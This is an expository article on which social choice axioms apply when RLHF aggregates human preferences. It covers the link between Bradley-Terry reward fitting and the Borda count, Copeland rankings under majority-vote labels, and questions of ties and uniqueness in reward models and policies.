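# Which social choice axioms still make sense when aggregating human preferences for RLHF

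## Voting rules, reward models and the question of which axioms carry over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will choose, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. People disagree about what makes a good response, so RLHF has to combine conflicting judgements into one standard. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have studied that problem since the 1950s, mostly for elections. They judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule must have for every possible set of ballots.

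An election usually picks a winner, whereas RLHF scores every response the language model could produce, including those nobody has read. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) argued that this difference makes some well-known axioms meaningless or less urgent.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with supervised learning. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Every pair of responses in a ranking became a comparison, so ranking four responses gave six comparisons and ranking nine gave 36.

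The next step fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives a real number to each pair of a prompt x and a response y. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which assumes that an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean an even chance. A gap of one point means a 73% chance for the better response, and a gap of two points 88%. Training then looks for the r that minimises the BT loss

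L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all comparisons, y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected. A comparison that the model gets right by two points adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gets wrong by two points adds 2.13. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes an objective based on the BT model as the most common one for reward models.

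This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that two reward functions imply the same choices and lead to the same final policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. Annotators' comparisons can therefore directly support only axioms about the gaps in reward between responses to the same prompt.

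The last step changes the language model itself, which one can view as a policy π(y|x), a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training maximises the expected reward minus 1/β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_base, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the model that training started with. If nothing else constrains the policy, the solution is

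π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

with the probabilities rescaled so that they sum to one. At β = 0 the language model stays as it was. As β grows, the policy piles more and more of its probability onto the highest-scoring responses, so that a small error in the reward can become a large one in behaviour. The letter is a trap for anyone who reads across this literature. In both Ouyang and colleagues' and Rafailov and colleagues' papers β multiplies the divergence penalty instead, the exponent becomes r/β, and a large β means a cautious policy.

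Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Its loss is still the BT loss, with a multiple of log(π/π_base) in place of the reward, so it treats conflicting judgements the same way BT training does.

### Estimation or aggregation

The Bradley-Terry (BT) model assumes that one reward function r underlies everyone's choices, with random error in each choice. If that holds, fitting r is an estimation problem with a correct answer, and more comparisons bring the fit closer to it.

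Suppose that 60% of comparisons favour y over y′. On the BT assumption, all annotators slightly prefer y, by about 0.41 points, but lapses of judgement often hide this preference. The same split would appear if 60% of the annotators always chose y and the other 40% always chose y′. If the data don't record who made each choice, the two cases are indistinguishable and produce the same fitted reward. That reward approximates a shared preference in the first case, but in the second it is a compromise whose terms depend on the loss function and were never deliberately chosen. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues treat reward modelling as preference aggregation when annotators truly disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call the aggregation inside RLHF "rather intransparent or flawed". Under ideal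 conditions, however, the BT loss ranks responses as a known voting rule, the Borda count, would.

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this figure does not separate differences of opinion from carelessness. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research on subjective tasks in which disagreement was reproducible and reflected legitimate differences of interpretation. By contrast, a small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that people often disagreed with their own earlier judgements. Ten participants judged identical response pairs again after three days, and they matched their earlier choice in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons (73.9% where they had first called one response much better, 58.6% where they had called it slightly better). If slips are independent, two people with identical tastes would agree with each other no more often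 than that. The sample is tiny and the task, judging how a chatbot uses its memory of a user, is unusually personal, so the 68.0% figure should not be applied to InstructGPT. The experiment does show that a raw agreement rate is a poor measure of how much people's values conflict. The case for aggregation still holds, because it requires only that some of the disagreement reflect real differences, and collecting more data would not remove those.

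### What a voting rule returns

A voting rule takes a profile, which contains all voters' preferences, and returns a collective result. An axiom is a requirement that the rule must meet for every possible profile. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists anonymity (the rule treats voters alike), neutrality (it treats candidates alike), Pareto efficiency, monotonicity and Condorcet consistency among the core examples. Condorcet consistency requires the rule to pick a candidate who beats every other candidate by majority whenever such a candidate exists.

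Axioms are most useful where nobody can check the result against a correct answer. Test accuracy is an average, so a model can score well while failing badly on some inputs, whereas a rule violates an axiom if it fails on even one profile. Because axioms are this strict, attractive ones often exclude one another. Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 concerns rules that turn any profile over three or more alternatives into a complete and transitive ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and orders A and B based only on how voters order A and B, then it is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's ranking always prevails. Choosing a voting rule therefore means choosing which axioms to give up, and it helps to know beforehand which of them matter for the purpose.

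Much depends on what a rule outputs. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, distinguishes social choice functions, which return one winner, from social welfare functions, which return a ranking. RLHF also needs rules that return a score for each alternative and rules that return a lottery (a probability distribution over the alternatives).

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the results can differ. Of 23 voters, four rank three alternatives A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The majority preferences form a cycle: A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8.

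| Output | Rule | Result on these 23 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| One winner | Instant runoff | A |
| Ranking | Ranked pairs | B, C, A |
| Score for each alternative | Bradley-Terry fit | C 0.117, B 0.058, A −0.175 |
| Lottery | Maximal lottery | A 3/11, B 7/11, C 1/11 |

Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by one vote. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and takes the ranking from the other two. The Bradley-Terry scores average zero here by convention. A maximal lottery is a distribution that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin, and on this profile it weights B heavily.

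Scores show how far apart the alternatives are as well as their order, and the policy formula uses those distances. With a base model that gives A, B and C equal probability, the BT scores in the table yield a policy that answers C 37% of the time, B 35% and A 28% at β = 1. At β = 10, the shares are 62% for C, 35% for B and 3% for A. An axiom that constrains only the order of the scores permits both policies, along with any stretching of the scores that keeps the order. RLHF therefore also produces a lottery, but derives it from scores. In this example, that lottery gives the most weight to C, which receives the least weight in the maximal lottery.

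### Four differences and two tests

Dai and Fleisig set elections and preference modelling side by side under four heads: the alternatives, the inputs, the goal and the evaluation.

An election has a few fixed alternatives, whereas in RLHF the alternatives form an infinite, structured space in which similar texts lie close together, and evaluators see only samples from it. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt together with its response as one alternative, because the reward model must eventually score any such pair, and they assume that all alternatives are commensurable. This is a strong assumption. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss does not change when all scores for one prompt rise by the same amount, so any comparison between a poem and a tax answer comes from the model's shared parameters rather than from a comparison a person made. *Enforcing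 Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most existing work connecting alignment to social choice keeps the classic setting, in which alternatives have no structure.

The inputs to RLHF differ from those of a textbook election, in which each member of a fixed electorate ranks every candidate. An RLHF evaluator judges only a small subset of the alternatives, few evaluators judge any given alternative, and the evaluators may not represent the people the model will affect. The partial judgments matter for an axiom about the alternative that "most voters rank first", since no evaluator ranks all the responses a model could give.

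An election aims to choose one winner or a short list of winners, while preference modelling aims to find a function that measures the quality of any alternative, seen or unseen. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that has to rate the present candidates and every candidate who might ever stand. They therefore define a "preference modeling voting rule" as a function from alternatives, represented as feature vectors, to real-valued scores that stand for the population's assessment.

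The two fields also evaluate their methods differently. Social choice theorists check axioms, or they measure distortion, the welfare a rule can lose in the worst case because ballots do not record how strongly voters feel. Machine-learning researchers test how well a reward model predicts new comparisons, or how good a policy it produces. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. These figures are useful evidence of generalisation, but they cannot show that the aggregation was fair. On any pair where people are split, the best prediction of a random annotator's choice is the majority's choice, so a model that ignored every minority would get the highest possible accuracy.

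Dai and Fleisig derive two requirements for an axiom from these differences. It must apply to scores, not just to single winners, and it must distinguish what holds across all alternatives and voters from what holds only for the alternatives and ballots in the training data.

Unanimity illustrates how the tests apply. The classical version says that if every voter prefers a to b, the rule must rank a above b. It passes the test about scores almost unchanged, as the requirement that r(a) exceed r(b). But it is unclear who the voters are and which responses the axiom covers. The voters could be the 40 contractors or the millions of people who will use the model, and a and b could be responses that somebody labelled or any two responses at all. A developer who has the contractors' complete preferences over a set of responses can check the narrow reading, but no developer can verify the wide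 reading by inspection, because it covers people and responses outside the data. Halpern and colleagues split the problem further, into generalisation to new responses, new prompts and new annotators, and add that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. Dai and Fleisig restate unanimity, consistency and Condorcet consistency with a margin by which the scores must differ.

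### The claim about resolvability, majority and strategyproofness

They do not restate every axiom. They define resolvability as a voting rule producing no ties, and majority as the requirement that an alternative most voters rank first should win. They write that these two "have no clear translation to the preference model setting" because choosing a single winner is no longer the main objective. They call strategyproofness, the requirement that no voter can gain by misreporting preferences, "a less pressing concern" when there are very many alternatives and the final outcome is "a scoring rule rather than a single winner".

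The argument takes two sentences and a footnote, with no theorem or worked example, and its heading says only that such axioms "may not apply". The footnote cites a result on binary classification, where around 10% of evaluators had to act together to substantially change a learned model's output. That result concerns how much a group can move the model, which is a separate question from whether an individual gains by lying. A brief conjecture is reasonable in a short workshop paper meant to map one field onto another, but it needs testing before anyone builds on it.

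Dai and Fleisig use "scoring rule" to mean a function that assigns a score to any alternative, with or without ranked ballots behind it. In voting theory, the term means a method that awards points for places on a ballot. In the Borda count, the standard example, a voter's top choice among m alternatives receives m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to zero. Such a method normally then selects a winner, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. By that theorem, any deterministic rule that picks one winner from three or more alternatives, lets every alternative win on some profile and is not a dictatorship gives some voter, on some profile, a reason to misreport. Dai and Fleisig's remark would therefore be wrong if "scoring rule" had its voting-theory meaning.

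Dai and Fleisig's claim about resolvability and majority is about meaning. They say that nobody has a good way to state these axioms for scores. A single sensible restatement would refute that, and candidates exist. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) applies each axiom to the ranking that a reward induces, so majority consistency requires that a response most voters rank first receive the highest reward. This version works for a finite list of responses that every voter has ranked. It can be applied to scores, though only by ignoring the distances between them, and it does not cover unseen responses. Dai and Fleisig's claim about strategyproofness is about how much the axiom matters. The axiom still makes sense for scores, and only an analysis of what annotators stand to gain can show whether it matters less.

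Conitzer and colleagues, writing at the same time, have a different emphasis. Their position paper, which grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, proposes that developers use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They too think that an axiom's relevance depends on the application. They note that protection against people voting several times under false names matters in an internet vote but is pointless in a faculty meeting where everyone raises a hand. The concepts they pick out for RLHF, however, include strategic voting, along with anonymity and independence of clones, the requirement that near-copies of a response should not change the outcome. Dai and Fleisig, who regard axioms as one perspective among several and give distortion a key place, describe this as an axiomatic approach with an emphasis on voter behaviour. That description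 fits the discussion of strategic voting better than that of clones, which concerns the alternatives rather than the voters.

The two papers differ on strategy. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. An honest report makes the average 5, while reporting 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the evaluator's true rating. If the median is used instead, exaggerating does not help, because the result is 6 either way. The example shows that producing a score rather than a winner does not by itself remove the incentive to exaggerate. With only three raters, it does not settle how strong that incentive is among thousands of annotators whose comparisons all train one neural network.

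Conitzer and colleagues also question whether the pipeline has to end in a score for every response. In one proposal, a jury ranks a handful of responses, an explicit social welfare function merges the rankings, and reward training starts from the merged result. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each candidate response, a social choice function picks one winner for each prompt, and the language model learns from the winners through ordinary supervised training. In this second design, the majority axiom applies to the candidates in its textbook form, and a tie would leave the developer without a response to train on. Dai and Fleisig's objection therefore holds, if at all, for the standard pipeline with a reward model in the middle, which most of the later theorems also concern.

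## The voting rule inside a standard reward model

The link between the BT loss and the Borda count has a short proof that works even when annotators' choices do not follow the BT assumption. To understand how the standard pipeline treats disagreement, we can therefore start from what voting theorists know about Borda.

### Why the BT loss ranks by Borda score

Fix one prompt. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The Borda score of y is its chance of beating a random draw from D,

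Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)],

where a comparison of y with itself counts as half a win. If D is uniform, this score orders responses just as Borda points on ballots do. With unlimited data, the BT loss becomes

L(r) = −E_{y,z}[P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))].

Two terms in this average involve a given pair y and z, one for the cases where y wins and one for the cases where z wins. Write s for σ(r(y) − r(z)), the model's predicted chance that y wins. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so a small rise in r(y) changes the two terms together in proportion to

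−P(y ≻ z)(1 − s) + (1 − P(y ≻ z))s = s − P(y ≻ z),

which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Averaging over all rivals gives

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At a minimum this derivative is zero for every response that D can produce, so

Borda(y) = E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

Define f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))]. This function is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof, which follows Halpern and colleagues, does not assume that the annotators' choices came from one shared reward function. It also explains the BT scores in the earlier 23-ballot example, where C, B and A have 25, 24 and 20 Borda points.

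Ernst Zermelo derived the equation behind the proof in 1929 while working out how to rate chess players. His paper, translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), opens with tournaments in which every player meets every other equally often and the number of games won determines the ranking. David and Edwards (2001) recount in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that statisticians overlooked the paper until John Moon and Leo Moser drew attention to it in the mid-1960s. By then Bradley and Terry had found the equation independently, and so had Lester Ford. According to Halpern and colleagues, all these early versions assumed that win probabilities follow the BT model, and the statement closest to the general theorem came from Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*.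 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They apply it to any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

### What the theorem assumes

The developer must know P(y ≻ z) for every pair, which in practice requires unlimited comparisons. The responses in each comparison must be independent draws from D. Every response must have its own score, which fitting can adjust without changing any other score. The loss must have a finite minimiser.

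Independent draws matter because they give every response the same mix of rivals, as in Zermelo's round-robin tournaments. If a developer compares some responses mainly with strong rivals and others mainly with weak ones, the Bradley-Terry fit corrects for the difference, so a response can get a higher reward than another despite winning a smaller share of its comparisons.

The least realistic assumption is that each response's score can be set independently, since a neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward restricted to linear functions of a response's features cannot implement Borda. A later section covers the resulting failures.

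The loss has no finite minimiser whenever annotators unanimously prefer every response in one group to every response outside it, because widening the gap between the groups' scores always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², which guarantees a unique finite minimiser. If the developer draws pairs uniformly, this minimiser still ranks responses by Borda score, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

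### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters and three colours. Two voters rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five voters rank blue first and it therefore beats each of the other colours by 3 to 2.

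The BT scores follow from the condition that each colour's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Set green's score to zero and count each pair once. Red wins all its comparisons with green and 40% of those with blue, and blue wins 60% against each rival, so

σ(r_red) + σ(r_red − r_blue) = 1.4

σ(r_blue) + σ(r_blue − r_red) = 1.2.

The solution is about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

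| Comparison | Actual share for the first colour | BT prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 100% | 82.4% |
| Red against blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 77.6% |

Every prediction is wrong by 17.6 percentage points, and the model predicts the wrong majority for red against blue. The errors cancel within each colour. For example, the model underestimates how often red beats green and overestimates how often red beats blue by the same amount. More data would not help, because no three scores can reproduce these percentages.

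With a base model that gives the colours equal probability, the policy at β = 1 answers red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. At β = 10 it answers red about 95% of the time and blue about 5%. These frequencies also depend on the base model, because the rewards only multiply its probabilities. At β = 1, training raises the odds of red against blue by a factor of 1.36, so if the base model made blue twice as likely as red, blue would remain the more common answer. In general, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to the base model, but not which end up most frequent.

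Maura-Rivero and colleagues also ran the example on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 comparisons, each by drawing two colours and a voter at random, trained a reward model on them, and then optimised a policy against that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy answered red almost every time, as the formula predicts for a large β. The experiment confirms the theorem for a neural network, but in a setting with three one-word answers and many comparisons per pair, so the network had little need to generalise.

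The result also depends on how often green appears in the comparisons. Under the Borda formula, red leads blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn from D. The three blue voters could also have made blue win by claiming to prefer green to red. A later section examines this incentive to misreport.

### Broad acceptability and the charge of blandness

Red comes out ahead because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five voters rank blue last. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a sharper case, with known utilities for three options. Option a gives 60% of people a utility of 10 and the rest 0. Option b gives 90% of people a utility of 3 and the rest 1, and option c gives everyone 2. Option a beats each rival by 60 to 40 and has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Option b still gets the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because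 it beats c by 90 to 10.

The same effect appeared in a simulation where the options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone. An option above 0.8 was worth either twice its value or nothing, with equal probability. The option 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda score of 0.5, the same as the uncontroversial option 0.4. The fitted BT scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

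Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromise responses that no group strongly objects to over responses backed by a narrower majority. They also report the classic complaint that moderate approval from everyone can give bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Broad acceptability may be what a developer wants for a medical answer or a summary of a political dispute, but it is a worse guide for a poem or a joke. The theorem does not establish that Borda is why a deployed chatbot sounds bland, since Halpern and colleagues note that strong optimisation can narrow a model's output even when the reward supports a wider range.

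In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, the economist Eric Maskin defends Borda as a rule that can reflect how strongly people feel. In the colour example, the two voters who prefer red to blue both rank green between those colours, a gap of two places. The three who prefer blue to red rank the two colours next to each other, a gap of one. The gaps add up to four places for red and three for blue, which gives red its one-point lead. If a wider gap means a stronger preference, the two voters should outweigh the three, as they do under Borda.

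Gaps in a ranking are weak evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another, though, because they depend on which other responses happen to be in the comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and find information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoying. For the low-income minority, that information may decide whether they can afford to study. If the only choice is between including it and leaving it out, there is no third response to reveal the minority's stronger interest, so Borda follows the majority.

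The voters can also be different sets of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%. Pooling the data thus produced a compromise nobody had specified. This result is not evidence for Borda in particular, since many other ways of combining the two standards would also have produced a rate in between.

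### How majority-vote labels change the rule

A developer can switch to a different voting rule without changing the loss function. Suppose several annotators judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 if most annotators prefer y and 0 if most prefer z. Under a uniform D, averaging these values for a response y over every other response z gives the share of responses that y beats by majority, which is its Copeland score divided by a constant. The earlier proof still applies, so the reward model now ranks responses by the Copeland rule.

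*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) proposes this procedure as a minimal change to reward modelling and shows that the result satisfies majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent deployments already reduce their labels to majority votes, treating the size of the majority as noise. *Differential Voting* (2026) instead replaces the BT loss with losses meant to recover Copeland or the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees least with voters' pairwise preferences.

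In the colour example, blue now beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so blue moves to the top. The drawback is that the unanimous preference for red over green counts no more than the 3-to-2 preference for blue over red.

Majority labels also make the distances between scores hard to interpret. Blue now wins all its comparisons, so the loss has no finite minimiser, as happens whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A penalty on large scores restores a finite minimiser, but the distances then depend on the penalty's strength. Adding (λ/2) Σ r² to the summed loss over the three pairs gives scores of about 1.76, 0 and −1.76 for blue, red and green at λ = 0.1, and about 3.4, 0 and −3.4 at λ = 0.01. With the same voters, a uniform base model and β = 1, the policy answers blue 83% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. Early stopping, or any other technique that keeps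 a network's scores finite, affects the distances in a similar way.

The result also depends on how many annotators judge each pair. With one annotator per pair, the majority vote is that person's choice, and the rule remains Borda. Suppose the developer draws annotators at random from a large population that splits 40 to 60 between the two colour rankings. With three annotators per pair, the recorded label ranks blue above red 64.8% of the time, and blue above green equally often, but red still gets the higher reward. With five, both figures rise to 68.3%, and blue gets the higher reward.

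## Resolvability: ties and uniqueness when the output is a score

Dai and Fleisig use "resolvability" to mean that a voting rule produces no ties. Voting theorists distinguish several versions of this idea. Resoluteness requires exactly one winner on every profile. Nicolaus Tideman's resolvability allows a tie if adding one suitable ballot would leave a single winner. Douglas Woodall's version requires only that the probability of a tie approach zero as the number of voters submitting random rankings grows.

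### Why fair voting rules sometimes tie

Suppose one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a. If the two voters exchange ballots, a rule that treats voters alike must return the same winner as before. But the exchange has the same effect as swapping the names a and b, so a rule that treats candidates alike must now return the other candidate. No single winner meets both requirements, so a resolute rule, which always picks one winner, must favour either a voter, as a chair's casting vote does, or a candidate, as alphabetical tie-breaking does.

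Borda meets Tideman's condition, because an extra ballot that puts one of the tied winners first gives it at least one point more than any rival. Copeland fails the condition, as the earlier 23-ballot example shows if every ballot counts twice. A then beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 6 and C beats A by 14. No single extra ballot can overturn any of these results, so all three alternatives stay tied on one win each. Copeland also fails Woodall's version, because with three candidates and random rankings, the chance of such a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows. Majority-vote labels make a reward model rank by Copeland instead of Borda, so they also make persistent ties possible.

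### When two responses get the same score

The most literal translation to reward models is that no two responses may get the same score. With the two opposed voters, any rule that treats all voters alike and all responses alike violates this, since r(a) − r(b) must equal r(b) − r(a), which makes both zero.

A tie in an election leaves the seat empty, whereas equal scores are a complete output that the policy formula can use directly. Training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β r), so two responses with the same reward keep the odds they had in the base model. If the base model produced response a three times as often as response b, the trained policy does too. In the cycle above, majority labels give A, B and C equal scores, so the trained policy is the same as the base model.

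Near-ties also matter less than in an election, where one vote can change the winner. Suppose a population is evenly divided over a pair of responses, and a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of that pair from different people. The probability of an exact tie is only 0.8%. A typical sampling error of half a percentage point gives one response a score lead of 0.02, which multiplies its odds by 1.02 at β = 1 and by 1.22 at β = 10. Because this lead is noise, a smaller effect on the policy is better.

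Ties are harmless where the annotators' judgements balance, but a rule that can tie all responses regardless of the judgements is useless. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* leaves out losses such as max(0, t), where t is the amount by which the rejected response outscores the chosen one. Giving every response a score of zero minimises such a loss, whatever the annotators chose.

### Whether comparisons determine the rewards

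Ties can also arise between whole reward functions, and these are much closer to an election without a winner. If two functions fit the comparisons equally well but lead to different policies, the developer cannot use the data to choose between them.

When each response to a single prompt has its own score, the BT loss has a finite minimiser that is unique up to a constant added to all scores exactly when, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and David Hunter restated it in 2004. Equivalently, in a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once, one can get from any response to any other by following arrows.

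To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some group never loses to the rest. If it has won at least one comparison with the rest, raising all its scores by the same amount always lowers the loss, so no finite minimum exists. If nobody has compared it with the rest, raising its scores this way doesn't change the loss, so the minimum, if one exists, is not unique.

The condition is also sufficient. Let M be the distance between the highest and lowest of m scores. Two adjacent scores in the sorted list must differ by at least M/(m − 1), and some response below that gap has beaten one above it. That comparison alone adds more than M/(m − 1) to the loss, so very spread-out scores can't be optimal and a finite minimum exists. The loss is strictly convex in the score difference between any two responses that somebody compared, and when the arrows connect all the responses, those differences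 determine all the others.

Suppose A has beaten B in all ten of their comparisons. The loss is 1.27 when A's score is two points above B's, 0.067 at five points and 0.0005 at ten, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum. If B had won one of the ten, the loss would have been lowest at a gap of 2.2 points. As the gap grows without limit, the policy formula drives B's probability to zero for any positive β, so the penalty for leaving the base model no longer keeps that probability above zero. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* deals with the missing minimum by accepting any ranking that parameters arbitrarily close to optimal can produce. This ranks A above B but doesn't determine the size of the gap, which the policy also depends on.

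The condition often fails in practice. When only one annotator has ranked a prompt's responses, the last-ranked response has no wins, so the condition fails no matter how many responses were ranked.

Suppose annotators compared A with B and C with D, but never compared across the two pairs. A won 60% of the time and C 80%. The data determine a gap of 0.41 points between A and B and one of 1.39 between C and D, but not the distance between the pairs. The scores (0.41, 0, −0.61, −2) and (0.41, 0, 3.39, 2) for A, B, C and D therefore fit equally well. If all four are responses to one prompt, with a uniform base model and β = 1, A and B together get 79% of the probability under the first set of scores and 6% under the second.

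If A and B answer one prompt and C and D answer another, adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A dataset of 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 such constants undetermined, yet it can still determine a single policy. The constants do matter when comparing scores across prompts, for instance when flagging every answer below a fixed threshold.

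The penalty on large scores introduced earlier also fixes whatever the comparisons leave undetermined, but partly by convention. In the example with four responses to one prompt, even a very slight penalty makes each pair's scores average zero, which gives A and B 45% of the probability. This assumes that the two pairs are equally good on average, which no annotator said.

Sharing parameters across prompts can also make up for missing comparisons, but it relies on a different assumption, that each feature is worth the same on every prompt. If a reward is linear in length and politeness, comparisons on one prompt can determine both weights, and therefore the reward differences between responses to every other prompt. The fit is then unique, but it assumes that an extra sentence is worth as much in a poem as in an answer about taxes. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of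 every comparison, so the comparisons cannot determine its weight. For a deep network, uniqueness is not guaranteed in general because the loss is not convex in the weights. Two training runs on the same comparisons can give different scores to responses outside the data.

### Whether the policy is unique

One can also apply the requirement to the policy alone. Standard RLHF satisfies it once the score gaps between responses to the same prompt are known. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the divergence from the base model is strictly convex, so exactly one policy maximises the objective. Without the divergence penalty, any division of probability among the top-scoring responses would be optimal.

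Maximal lotteries, which are computed directly from majority margins, without a reward, are usually unique. Halpern and colleagues note that a generic set of margins has exactly one, while degenerate ties can produce several. With three responses and no tied pair, either one response beats both others and gets all the probability, or the three form a cycle and each gets a share proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 23-ballot example, the margins are 3 between B and C, 7 between C and A, and 1 between A and B, so the shares are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. With two opposed voters, the only margin is zero, so every lottery over a and b is maximal, including one that always answers a.

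A penalty for leaving the base model removes this ambiguity. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies compete to produce the preferred response. In the regularised version, each policy's payoff is its chance of winning minus τ times its divergence from the base model. Halpern and colleagues credit Rémi Munos and colleagues with the result that this game has exactly one equilibrium. The chance of winning is linear in a policy's probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is exactly one best reply to any opponent. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so if p and q were both equilibrium policies, both would be best replies to p and would therefore be the same policy.

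The base model now breaks ties. If it answers a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time, and two voters disagree about which is better, standard RLHF and the regularised game both keep those probabilities. The outcome is unique because the method no longer treats the two responses equally. With a uniform base model, the outcome would be both unique and even-handed, which is impossible under a rule that names a single winner.

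### Indifference and even division

A developer can also give annotators no way to declare a tie, but this hides whether an even split reflects disagreement or indifference. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. The average utility is equal, and annotators who choose what they prefer split evenly. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, favours the first response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A 50:50 split could also come from a pair between which everyone is indifferent. Either response would do then, whereas an evenly divided public might be better served by asking the user what they want.

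An even split can come from hidden indifference as well as from noisy judgements or permanent camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) models hidden indifference as people who see no difference and pick at random because they have to answer. It proves that no test on anonymous choices can tell any two of these three sources apart more reliably than a coin toss.

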